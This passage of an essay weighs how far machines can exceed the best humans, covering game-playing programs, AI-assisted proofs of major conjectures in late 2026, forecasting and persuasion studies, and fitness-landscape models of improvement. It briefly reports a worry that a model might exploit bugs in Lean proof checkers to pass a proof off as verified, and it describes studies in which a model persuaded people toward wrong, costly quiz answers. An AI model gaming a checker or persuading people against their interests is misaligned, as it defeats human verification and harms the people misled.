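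Logic sets a different kind of limit. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that a mathematical theory can't prove every true statement about arithmetic if it covers basic arithmetic, never contradicts itself, and has axioms that a computer can list. Adding axioms settles some of the unproved statements but always leaves others. Penrose has argued that this makes people superior to computers, because we can see that such a statement is true even though the machine can't prove it. The usual reply is that we can see this only if we know that the machine's axioms never lead to a contradiction, and nobody could be sure of that for a program as complicated as a mind.

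Intelligence also can't remove the unpredictability of chaotic systems such as the weather, where small measurement errors grow exponentially. If the errors double every two days, extending a forecast by 20 days requires measurements about 1,000 times as accurate, and extending it by 40 days requires about a million times the accuracy. Better reasoning can't supply the missing measurements, but it can help in other ways, such as by predicting averages, choosing where to measure, or designing a building that will survive any likely storm.

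Experiments also take time. To learn whether a drug prevents deaths over five years, researchers have to wait five years, unless they can simulate the human body accurately enough or find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the result.

All these limits apply to people too, and none is at the human level. Genewein and colleagues add that we can rarely use the limits to determine whether a particular achievement, such as curing ageing, is possible.

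### Whether computers have the higher limit

As far as anyone can tell, physics allows far more computing in machines than in brains. A computer can be larger than a brain, use more than 20 watts and send signals about two million times as fast as an axon does. If a computer can simulate everything a brain does, which Penrose would dispute, it can match any brain and use its spare speed and memory to do more.

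Someone could try to close the gap by growing a huge mass of neurons with an artificial blood supply, which would remove the limits that diet and birth place on brain size. But axons would still carry its signals at the same speed, and the thinnest ones would still be noisy.

Physics doesn't provide a way to convert computing into intelligence. Lloyd's figures count every change in a system's state, so a kilogram of hot plasma may perform a vast number of operations without thinking. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) likewise treats limits such as Landauer's as distant reference points for efficiency, and doesn't offer a universal score for intelligence. Deutsch could accept every number in this comparison, since he already agrees that machines can have more speed and memory than people. The numbers also don't show whether anyone can find a program that makes good use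 of the hardware, and Carlsmith warns that the right software may be very hard to create.

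## How far machines have passed the best humans

Computers can do far more arithmetic than brains, but that makes them more intelligent only if someone finds programs that use it well. One way to check whether anyone has is to compare machines with people on tasks both can do. If a machine beats the best human at a task, the best human was below the limit for that task. The machine may be below the limit too, so its lead is only the minimum distance between the best human and the limit.

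### Board games

Board games are a good place to start because the winner is clear, and for some we know the result of perfect play.

| Game | Possible positions | The best people | Result of perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 5,478 | Play perfectly | Draw |
| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ | Marion Tinsley lost seven games in 45 years | Draw |
| Chess | About 5 × 10⁴⁴ | About 770 rating points below the best programs | Unknown, but probably a draw |
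| Go | About 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ | Can lose to the best programs even with two free stones | Unknown |

Tinsley, an American mathematician, was probably the best checkers player who ever lived. Two of his seven losses were to Chinook, a program by Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta. He still won their 1992 match, but had to withdraw from a rematch in 1994, according to IEEE Spectrum (2007). Schaeffer's team had also been working since 1989 on solving the game completely, and they finished in 2007. Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers* reports that the work kept dozens of computers busy for 18 years. The method was:

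1. Start from finished games and work backwards, to find the correct result of every position with ten pieces or fewer.
2. Search forwards from the opening position until the lines of play reach positions with known results.
3. For every move the opponent could make, look for one reply that avoids losing, and ignore the other replies.

Because of the last step, the computers had to examine only about 10¹⁴ of the 5 × 10²⁰ positions. The calculation showed that neither side can force a win.

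Tinsley's results were close to the best anyone could achieve, since even a perfect player can only draw against an opponent who makes no mistakes. Human understanding of checkers was further from perfect. Grayson (2007) describes a position that masters had considered a win for White for 97 years, until Chinook showed in less than a second that they were wrong. Schaeffer said that nobody alive could beat the finished program, though a person who played perfectly might draw.

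In chess the gap shows in the results too. Magnus Carlsen reached a rating of 2,882 in 2014, the highest of any human, while the program Stockfish is rated at about 3,650. By the usual formula, a player who is 768 points behind should score

1 / (1 + 10^(768/400)) ≈ 0.012

points per game, or about one point in 80 games. This is only a rough guide, because programs earn their ratings by playing each other. Handicap games are more direct. In 2016 the program Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, then one of the world's leading players, and gave him a different head start in each, such as an extra pawn or several free moves. Komodo drew three and won the fourth.

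Computers have used the same backwards method to work out perfect play for chess positions with very few pieces, so we can measure people against it. In the 1970s the grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win with a king and queen against a king and rook, with a program defending perfectly. Textbooks treated the position as a routine win. Perfect play would have won in 31 moves, but Browne failed to win in 50. After studying the program's moves, he tried again and succeeded on the 50th move.

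The best chess programs may be close to the limit of how well the game can be played. When they play each other from the normal starting position with plenty of time, they nearly always draw, so tournament organisers make them start from unbalanced openings. We would expect this many draws if perfect play leads to a draw and the programs rarely make a losing mistake. The draws are not conclusive evidence, because two programs that miss the same winning moves could also draw.

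Before AlphaGo, Go professionals commonly guessed that a perfect player could give them about three free stones, placed on the board before the game starts. In 2018 Tencent's program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, and he resigned after 77 moves. If the old guess was right, programs of that strength were already close to perfect. But the professionals had no perfect player to test themselves against, and they may have underestimated how much stronger one would be.

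Strong Go programs still make enormous mistakes. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, which is far stronger than any professional. The program learned to surround a ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones, which KataGo failed to defend until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned this method and won 14 games out of 15. So a machine can be far better than the best humans in ordinary games and still fall well short of perfect play.

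The best humans play noughts and crosses perfectly, come close to perfect play in checkers, and fall well short of it in chess and Go. How close people come to the limit therefore depends on the task.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Games may not tell us much about harder thinking, since they have fixed rules and players can win without inventing a new concept. Research mathematics is a more demanding comparison.

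The Riemann hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Near a large number t, about one number in every ln t is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up 1/ln t for every whole number up to x therefore gives an estimate of how many primes there are below x. For a trillion, the estimate is about 38,000 too high, out of 37.6 billion. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that for every x from 2,657 upwards, the error is less than

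√x × ln x / 8π.

For a trillion, this is about 1.1 million. Computers had confirmed such limits for many particular numbers, but they could never check every number. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and mathematicians then failed to prove it for more than 160 years (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for a proof.

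On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. According to his announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge had been trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and he found the right place to try the combination on the real problem. From then on, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me". His timeline begins with a related result from OpenAI on 6 October and ends on 16 November.

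The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people had ever written. An ordinary referee could not read it, so the mathematicians who use Lean checked it with software. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) announced the next day that the proof was correct. They had confirmed four things:

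1. The hypothesis as written in Lean is the one that mathematicians mean.
2. The code runs without errors.
3. It proves exactly that statement.
4. Several independently written checkers accept every step.

They used several checkers because a single one might contain a bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and some people worried that a model might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had just finished a checker with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that this checker verified the whole proof in a little over three minutes, using 64 processing threads.

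Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, objects that AI could not have done this alone. Alpöge is an exceptional mathematician who guided the work for months, and Marcus argues that AGI would not have needed him. This is a fair point about what Claude can do by itself, but it matters less for whether unaided humans are at the ceiling, because Alpöge and Claude together did what generations of mathematicians had failed to do. The standard set by Genewein and colleagues is harder to apply, because it requires a superintelligence to beat hundreds of thousands of person-years of coordinated expert work, and mathematicians have probably spent much less than that on the Riemann hypothesis.

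### Other results of late 2026

The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is the claim that any space that matches a four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function y = x³, which pairs each point on one line with a point on another. The function and its inverse are both continuous, but the graph of the inverse is vertical at zero, so the pairing isn't smooth in both directions. A different pairing of the two lines is. An "exotic" sphere matches the ordinary sphere continuously, but no pairing between them is smooth in both directions.

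Michael Freedman settled the continuous version of the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in 1982, but the smooth version stayed open for another 44 years. In six papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved the smooth version false by showing that there are exotic four-dimensional spheres, which match the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly. Lean, a program that checks proofs, has verified the proof for one exotic sphere, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The model computed a quantity that must be the same for any two spaces that match smoothly, and found that it was different for the exotic sphere and the ordinary one.

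Two days earlier Anthropic had posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which concerns operators, rules that move the points of a space in a linear way. If you spin a room around a vertical pole, the points of the floor move but stay on the floor, so the floor is an invariant subspace. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a space with well-behaved lengths and angles, has an invariant subspace of this kind. In 2023 Per Enflo, who had answered the question for a wider class of spaces, posted an argument that the answer was yes. Claude's counterexample shows that it is no. Go Check Yourself reports in *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) that the proof passes three separate Lean checkers and is about Hilbert spaces, not just the wider class. Anthropic says that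 an internal model produced the result and that its researchers confirmed the argument and improved the presentation. Marcus's objection therefore has much less force here than it did for the Riemann hypothesis.

Other fields had similar surprises in November. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts, 2026) describes OpenAI's solutions to what Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization. Both concern linear programming, the mathematics of problems like planning a factory's output with limited materials. One result is an efficient method whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. The other concerns the many-sided solid formed by the possible plans, and shows that some pairs of corners can have no short route between them along its edges. In the same month, the company Physical Superintelligence used an Anthropic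 model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The proof shows that quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about mostly random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than ordinary computers need.

AI companies may announce the problems their models solve and keep quiet about the rest. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on open problems on 6 October, but that number doesn't show how many problems the models tried. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the Riemann hypothesis is different because for decades people had named it in advance as a test. That seems right if the question is whether humans are the ceiling in mathematics, since even a handful of successes shows they aren't, however many failures went unreported. To know how often machines do better, we would need to count the failures too.

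Exams written in advance avoid this kind of selection. FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research group Epoch AI, is a set of research-level mathematics problems with definite answers. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version in September 2026. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave the same model 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. It got 49 right, at an average cost of less than three dollars per calculation.

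A typical problem in that set would take a world expert a day or less, so the physics result mostly shows that the model is fast and cheap. But several of the answers first marked wrong turned out to be correct, and the mistakes were in the human solutions. An exam can't measure ability much beyond that of the people who wrote its answers, because once a model makes fewer mistakes than they do, most disagreements with the answer key will be due to errors in the key.

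### Whether the thinking is different in kind

These results show that it is possible to do better than the best humans in several demanding subjects. They are weaker evidence for what Bostrom calls quality superintelligence, a mind that can have thoughts no human could have.

The model's proofs largely extend methods that people had started to develop. One of OpenAI's two routes to an exotic sphere uses "lasagna modules", which Kim Morrison defined with two colleagues. *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (Morrison, 2026) says that the proof follows a programme the three had helped to develop. Alpöge describes the Riemann proof as a descendant of an argument by Stepanov, who had proved a related statement for a different kind of number system.

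Speed and stamina could explain much of this. A person who wrote 100 lines of Lean a day would need about 465 years to write 17 million, so a mathematician with all of Claude's ideas might still not have finished. That explanation works less well for the invariant subspace problem, because Anthropic's paper is five pages long, according to the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* (2026). Mathematicians had plenty of time to write a paper of that length, but they hadn't found the argument.

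A machine can find something that people missed without thinking anything that people can't understand. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, reports that human experts have gone through the proof of his conjecture and understood it, as Deutsch would expect. The Riemann proof will be a better test of Deutsch's view. Alpöge expects that it "will be massively simplified". If it is, people may soon teach it in lectures. If mathematicians study it for years and still see only a long list of valid steps, quality superintelligence will look more plausible.

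Alpöge's description of the work provides a little evidence on the other side. The argument needed a chain of mathematical operations, and Claude suggested a length of √X, which Alpöge expected would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". But he added that it could hardly have been anything else. Like the chess grandmasters with AlphaZero's moves, he could see why the idea was right after Claude had found it.

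### Forecasting and persuasion

In some useful tasks, as in checkers, machines may have less room to surpass people than they had in Go. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the limit in both, because much of the remaining error comes from chance.

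Suppose an event has a true probability q, and someone forecasts p. Researchers often score forecasts by the squared difference between p and what happens, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The average score, where lower is better, is then

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first part is the error due to chance, and only the second depends on the forecaster. If q is 0.7, a perfect forecaster averages an error of 0.21, only slightly less than the 0.22 of someone who says 0.6.

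But q depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose half of these events really have a probability of 0.9 and the rest 0.5, and a better-informed forecaster can tell which are which. That forecaster's average score falls to 0.17. Some of the error that looked like chance to the less-informed forecaster was therefore due to missing information. The dispute is about how much of our present error is also due to missing information.

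In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, averaged 0.081 on its test ForecastBench, where lower scores are better. The best AI model averaged 0.101. Models had been improving by about 0.016 a year, and at that rate they would match the superforecasters in late 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that AI wouldn't get far ahead, so a tie wouldn't refute them. The models would have to keep improving at a similar rate after passing the best people.

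Predictions about the Riemann hypothesis show that forecasters can be a long way from the limit. Mowshowitz recounts that forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s as recently as July, and in about 2035 just before the announcement. Claude did no better when a user asked it for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window. It answered 0.05 per cent and called anything over 0.5 per cent badly miscalibrated. Its biggest mistake was not treating the question as a sign that someone might already have a proof. Chance had little to do with the final errors, because Alpöge had his result by 16 November. Better information would have removed the error, though one bad miss is weak evidence about forecasting in general.

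We have no formula for the upper limit of persuasion. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, had people take a quiz for money while a persuader argued for a particular answer in a live chat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, got people to choose its answer about eight percentage points more often than human persuaders did, although the humans earned a bonus for success. It also did better than the humans when arguing for wrong answers, which cost the quiz-takers money. That comes close to the kind of persuasion Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, but losing a small quiz bonus is very different from giving up one's savings. The human persuaders were also ordinary participants, not trained negotiators or salespeople.

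*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models in political conversations with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically for persuasion made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, so the models had not already reached a limit. But the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Listeners who know this have good reason to trust the models less, and the limit on persuasion may fall as people become more suspicious.

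### Work that is hard to check

Nearly all of machines' clearest victories over people are in work where someone can check the answer. A computer can check in minutes whether a proof is valid, but it may take ten years to learn whether a company chose a good strategy, and even then the company may have succeeded by luck. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly.

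The gap could have two causes. Machines may be worse at open-ended work, perhaps because they are harder to train without clear feedback. Or they may be better at it than we can tell, because the same lack of feedback makes good work hard to recognise. People's ability at such work is hard to judge for the same reason. We know that Carlsen is an exceptional chess player because he wins, but we have no comparable way to identify the world's best judge of character, or to say how far that person is from the best possible one.

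No single machine achieved all these victories. Stockfish can't prove theorems, the strongest mathematical results came from unreleased models from different companies, and the best public models still make mistakes on visual questions that most people find easy. A general model like GPT-6 Astra covers far more subjects than a chess program, but nobody has shown that any single system exceeds the best humans in all of them.

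## Whether step-by-step improvement gets stuck below the best design

Engineers reached most of these superhuman results through many improvements, each building on the last. This process can end at a local peak, a design that no small change improves even though better designs exist. In a 2008 essay on The Technium about the landscape of minds, Kevin Kelly warned that a mind's perfection at one kind of thinking "imprisons you locally". A less polished mind that changes more easily might get further.

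Kelly also sorted minds by what they can do about minds greater than themselves:

| Class | What the mind can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Imagine or recognise a greater mind |
| 2 | Imagine a greater mind but not design one |
| 3 | Design a greater mind |
| 4 | Design a greater mind that designs a greater one in turn, and so on |
| 5 | Create conditions in which a greater mind emerges, without being able to design it |

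People can imagine a greater mind, but Kelly didn't know whether we can design one. There might also be several thresholds, so a mind could design a better mind that can't cross the next threshold.

He added the last class after conversations with the historian George Dyson. Both thought the web and Google were already producing a mind without a designer. Training a neural network is a clearer example today, because engineers write the training procedure but not the abilities it produces. So people may be able to produce a greater mind without knowing how to design one, if the process doesn't get stuck on the way.

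### How a rugged landscape traps a climber

Biologists met this problem long before computer scientists did. The geneticist Sewall Wright presented a non-technical version of his theory of evolution at a congress in 1932, according to *Navigating the Landscape of Complexity*. If natural selection accepts only improvements, a species should stop at the first peak it reaches, so Wright looked for a way for a species to "continually find its way from lower to higher peaks", a phrase that Jerry Coyne, Nick Barton and Michael Turelli quote in *A Critique of Sewall Wright's Shifting Balance Theory of Evolution* (1997). He suggested that species divide into small groups, in which harmful genes sometimes spread by chance. One group might drift downhill, cross a valley and climb a higher peak, and its genes might then spread to the rest. Coyne and his colleagues found little evidence that this had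 often happened in nature, and thought ordinary selection could explain most adaptation.

*On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* (2025) recounts how Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues turned the picture into a mathematical model in the late 1980s. In their NK model, a design has N features that are each on or off, so there are 2^N possible designs. Each feature adds an amount to the design's height that depends on its own setting and the settings of K other features. The model picks these amounts at random.

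If K is 0, each feature has a best setting regardless of how the others are set. *Models of Extinction* points out that a climber can then reach the single peak from anywhere by changing one feature at a time and never going down. If K is N − 1, every feature affects every other, so changing one gives the design a new random height.

*Evolutionary accessibility of modular fitness landscapes* (2013) gives a short way to count the peaks in a fully random landscape. A design is a local peak if it is higher than its N neighbours, the designs that differ from it in one feature. Any of these N + 1 designs is equally likely to be the highest, so each design has a 1/(N + 1) chance of being a peak. The expected number of peaks is therefore

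2^N / (N + 1).

For N = 10, the expected number of local peaks is 1,024/11, or about 93, and only one of them is the global peak. For N = 20, it is about 50,000.

Landscapes between the two extremes are less of an obstacle than fully random ones. *Effect of group organization on the performance of cooperative processes* (2016) examined one with N = 16 and K = 5. It had 296 peaks, whereas a fully random landscape of that size would have nearly 3,900. The 295 local peaks were on average 81 per cent as high as the global peak, and the average design was 60 per cent as high. A climber stuck on a typical local peak would therefore be well above the average design, but still about a fifth below the best one.

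### Three switches and a fourth

A landscape with only three switches is small enough to check completely:

| Design | 000 | 001 | 010 | 100 | 011 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 9 |

From 000, changing one switch leads to a height of 4, 3 or 5. All of these are lower than 000's height of 6, so a climber that changes one switch at a time is stuck. If it can change two at once, it can also try 011, 101 and 110. It moves to 011, with a height of 7, and then a single change takes it to 111, the best design.

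The starting point matters too. Even when limited to single changes, a climber that always takes the largest gain reaches 111 from 001 or 010 by way of 011. From 100, it has two equally good moves, one to the dead end at 000 and the other to 101, from which it can reach 111.

The number of possible changes grows quickly with the size of the step. With 1,000 switches there are 1,000 single changes, about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples. Larger steps are practical only if the climber has a lot of computing power or a good idea of where to look. Better designs may also be better at searching, which is one reason for optimism. In *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, niplav simulated a climber that examined a wider area the higher it got. In nine of 14 runs it made at least one sudden jump after the first step. This is weak evidence, because niplav tried each landscape only once and generated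 the landscapes with a method for drawing realistic mountains, which have few sharp local peaks. niplav later wrote that they no longer endorsed the model much.

Another way out is to add a feature. Suppose the designs have a fourth switch, and the heights above are those with it off. The climber at 000 might then find this path:

| Change | First three switches | Fourth switch | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
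| Start | 000 | Off | 6 |
| Turn on the fourth | 000 | On | 6.5 |
| Turn on the third | 001 | On | 7 |
| Turn on the second | 011 | On | 8 |
| Turn on the first | 111 | On | 8.5 |
| Turn off the fourth | 111 | Off | 9 |

Each step changes one switch and improves the design. The fourth switch is off at the start and the end but on in between, like the wooden frame that builders put up to hold the stones of an arch and take away once the arch can stand by itself.

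It is lucky that this fourth switch opens a way up. In a fully random landscape, 000 is a peak because it is the highest of four designs, itself and its three neighbours, and a new neighbour would have only a one in five chance of being higher still. In general, a climber stuck on a peak with N switches needs about N + 1 new switches for an even chance of finding a way up. Adding a few features to a complicated design would therefore seldom help if the landscape were fully random.

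### Why many dimensions may mean fewer dead ends

A large neural network has billions of adjustable numbers instead of three switches. The chance that a random design is a peak, 1/(N + 1), becomes tiny as N grows. *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes* (2025) relates this to the biologist Ronald Fisher's old argument that peaks are rare when there are many dimensions. But a climber becomes more likely to be at a peak with each step up, because fewer of its neighbours are better. In a fully random landscape with a million features, a climber that accepts any improvement it finds gets stuck after about 14 steps on average.

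Extra dimensions help only if similar designs tend to have similar heights, as they do in biology. *Statistical Physics of Evolutionary Trajectories on Fitness Landscapes* (2013) reports that the genetic landscapes researchers have measured are far from fully random and look more like a single mountain with some bumps on it.

Neural networks also have smooth landscapes, in which a tiny change to one of the network's numbers makes a tiny difference to performance. Training repeatedly adjusts all the numbers in the direction that improves performance fastest, and can stall where the ground is flat. A flat spot is a peak only if the ground curves downwards in every direction. If each direction were as likely to curve up as down, the chance of a peak would be one in four with two directions and about one in 10³⁰ with 100. Nearly every flat spot would be like a mountain pass, which is the highest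 point on the road between two valleys but has higher ground on either side.

The directions in a real network aren't independent, so this calculation is only suggestive. But Yann Dauphin and colleagues (2014) found a similar pattern in small networks. Flat spots where the network performed badly had many ways up, and only those close to the best performance had few. Timur Garipov and colleagues (2018) trained the same network from different random settings and found that a simple curve of nearly constant performance could connect the results, so what had looked like separate peaks were points on the same ridge. Mathematicians have proved that training can't get stuck, but only for simplified networks, and they have found small networks in which it does.

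All this concerns one network, one set of data and one measure of performance. Even the best result under those conditions could be far below the best possible mind. For example, a language model's training starts by rewarding it for predicting human writing, so even if the training works perfectly, it may produce only an excellent imitation of what people already think.

### The abstraction barrier

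Genewein and colleagues discuss a hypothesis of this kind, the abstraction barrier, which their co-author Alexander Lerchner proposed. According to this hypothesis, AI systems that learn mainly from human products can't form basic concepts that humans lack. People got concepts such as force and cause from dealing with the world, then put them into words. A language model receives the words and can recombine them. In Lerchner's view, computation alone can't discover a new basic concept, because that requires connecting symbols to physical reality, which only something with experiences can do.

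If he is right, a single AI would have the same concepts available to it as we do, and could exceed us only in speed and memory. Deutsch reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite direction, since he thinks people can form any concept a machine could. Genewein and colleagues add that large groups of AI systems might still become superintelligent, even if no single member could pass the barrier.

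They support the hypothesis with a thought experiment about a modern model trained on the usual amount of text, but with only the scientific knowledge people had before Newton. They think the model would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity or quantum mechanics, because it would have no calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

That seems right, but no person could have done it either. Newton published his theory of gravity in 1687 and Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, and in the years between, thousands of people developed new mathematics and ran experiments. A fairer test would be whether the model could get to Newton's theory from Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Galileo's work on falling bodies. Even then, a model that can only read would be at a disadvantage, because Newton could do experiments.

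### Models that know only old texts

Researchers have started to carry out versions of this thought experiment. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed training a model on what people knew up to 1911 to see whether it could discover general relativity. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general test of whether AI can produce transformative science, based on whether it can rediscover known breakthroughs.

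Attempts to get AI to make Einstein-style breakthroughs have had poor results so far. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthroughs?"), summarises a report in *Nature* on several of them. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900. He then gave it descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, close to Einstein's idea of light quanta, but did not develop this. Most of its answers just imitated the way old books discuss physics.

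*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, with 13 billion adjustable numbers, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The researchers tested whether it could learn to write Python, a programming language that appeared 60 years later, by showing it a few example programs and giving it 100 tries at each problem. All its correct answers were single lines or small changes to the examples. In the most impressive one, the model saw a program that encoded a message by moving each letter five places forward, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands inverse operations, but with 100 tries, it could also have made a one-character change by luck.

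These models also contain some information from after their cut-off dates. Talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, probably because some modern texts were misdated or old books had new introductions. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check for such leaks that uses 2,344 historical events. A correct answer about an event after the cut-off suggests a leak, but a correct answer about an earlier event doesn't rule one out, because the training data may include a modern account of it. If a model trained on old text produced general relativity, people would need to be sure that its training data included no modern physics textbook.

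The failures don't support the abstraction barrier much either, because we would expect talkie to fail whether or not there is a barrier. Talkie is small by current standards, and its training text is full of scanning errors. Levine and colleagues found that models learned only 30 per cent as efficiently from ordinary machine-read copies of old texts as from copies people had typed out, though simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. They also trained a model with the same design as talkie on the modern web. It did better than talkie on most standard tests, but nobody would expect a model of that size to discover new physics.

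An experiment with simulated planets avoids the problem of leaks. According to 张, Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues gave a model data on many planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but they found that it had inferred a different wrong law for each system. So a model can learn useful patterns without finding the simple idea behind them.

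Other methods do better. Pablo Lemos and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 30 years of real data about the solar system, then used a second program to search for a short formula that matched what the network had learned. The program found Newton's law of gravity. But the researchers had built Newton's laws of motion, and with them the concept of force, into the network. Lerchner could say that people had supplied the difficult part.

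Mathematics provides some evidence against him. In May 2026 an AI system refuted a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. Mullainathan considers this a real conceptual advance, because the system introduced some small new abstractions instead of just searching through cases. But the system also relied on ideas from the literature, and he doesn't compare the result to Einstein's discoveries. If he is right, models can form at least minor concepts of their own, and the remaining question is how large those concepts can be.

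### Doing better than the examples

Even without new concepts, a model can do better than the people it learned from. *Transcendence*, by Edwin Zhang and colleagues (2024), describes a model trained on chess games by players rated 1,000 or lower on the website Lichess. When it nearly always chose the move to which it assigned the highest probability, it played at a level of about 1,500.

Suppose that in some position 40 per cent of the players find the best move, and the other 60 per cent split evenly among six bad ones, so that each bad move gets 10 per cent. Most players go wrong, but a model that always picks the most popular move plays the best one every time. In effect it takes a vote, which the best move wins because people's mistakes are split among different moves.

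Voting can't correct a mistake that most players share or find a good move that hardly anyone plays. Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, apparently because those players' choices were less varied. So this method can produce a model that plays better than the people it learned from, but probably not much better than the best of them.

AlphaZero avoids this limit because it learns without human games. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search then looks several moves ahead and usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. The program trains the network to choose the move the search found, which improves the next search. Genewein and colleagues describe this as improvement through data alone, since the system's design stays the same.

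In chess and Go, learning from people first can even lead to a lower peak. David Silver and colleagues (2017) developed AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go. They also trained a similar network on the games of strong human players. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

Playing against itself also gives a program an opponent that improves along with it. In Web of Stories' *The two-dimensional landscape of evolution*, the computer scientist Danny Hillis explains why this helps. He used artificial evolution to produce methods for sorting numbers, and they tended to get stuck when they were good but not perfect. So he also evolved the test cases, favouring those that exposed mistakes. Whenever a sorting method settled on a local peak, new test cases evolved that it failed, and its score fell until the method had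 to move on. In his 1990 paper, this reduced the number of comparisons in the best evolved method for sorting 16 numbers from 65 to 61. The best human design used 60.

Playing against an improving opponent doesn't remove every dead end. KataGo also learned by playing itself, and its weakness with ring-shaped groups probably survived because its practice opponents rarely attacked them. Few subjects are like Go, where a computer can play millions of games and determine exactly who won each one.

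### Whether practice adds abilities

Language models now do something similar to self-play. After learning from human text, they practise on problems with checkable answers, which makes successful ways of reasoning more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only brings out what it could already do.

Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better with one try at each problem, but the original models solved more problems when both had hundreds of tries. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each try, for example, has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. Training might raise the 1 per cent to 90 without enabling the model to solve anything new. It might also make the model stop trying unusual approaches, and so fail at a few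 problems it used to solve.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025), at Nvidia, trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the original had failed on every try it was allowed. The two results are compatible, since short training may mostly bring out existing abilities while longer training adds to them.

The distinction between learning new kinds of step and performing known ones more reliably matters less for long pieces of work. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 steps in a row, and a model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time. Its chance of completing the proof is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10⁴⁶, so in practice it would never succeed. If training raises its reliability to 99.9 per cent per step, the chance becomes 37 per cent. The model can now prove things that were out of its reach, without having learned any new kind of step.

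Whichever explanation is right, the mathematical results of late 2026 show that models can surpass the best human work in some subjects. One of these results is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Human experts did not yet understand it when *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (Humphries, 2026) discussed it a few days after its release. So learning from human data doesn't by itself limit models to the level of the best humans, at least where a computer can check the answers.

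### Whether today's methods are a local peak

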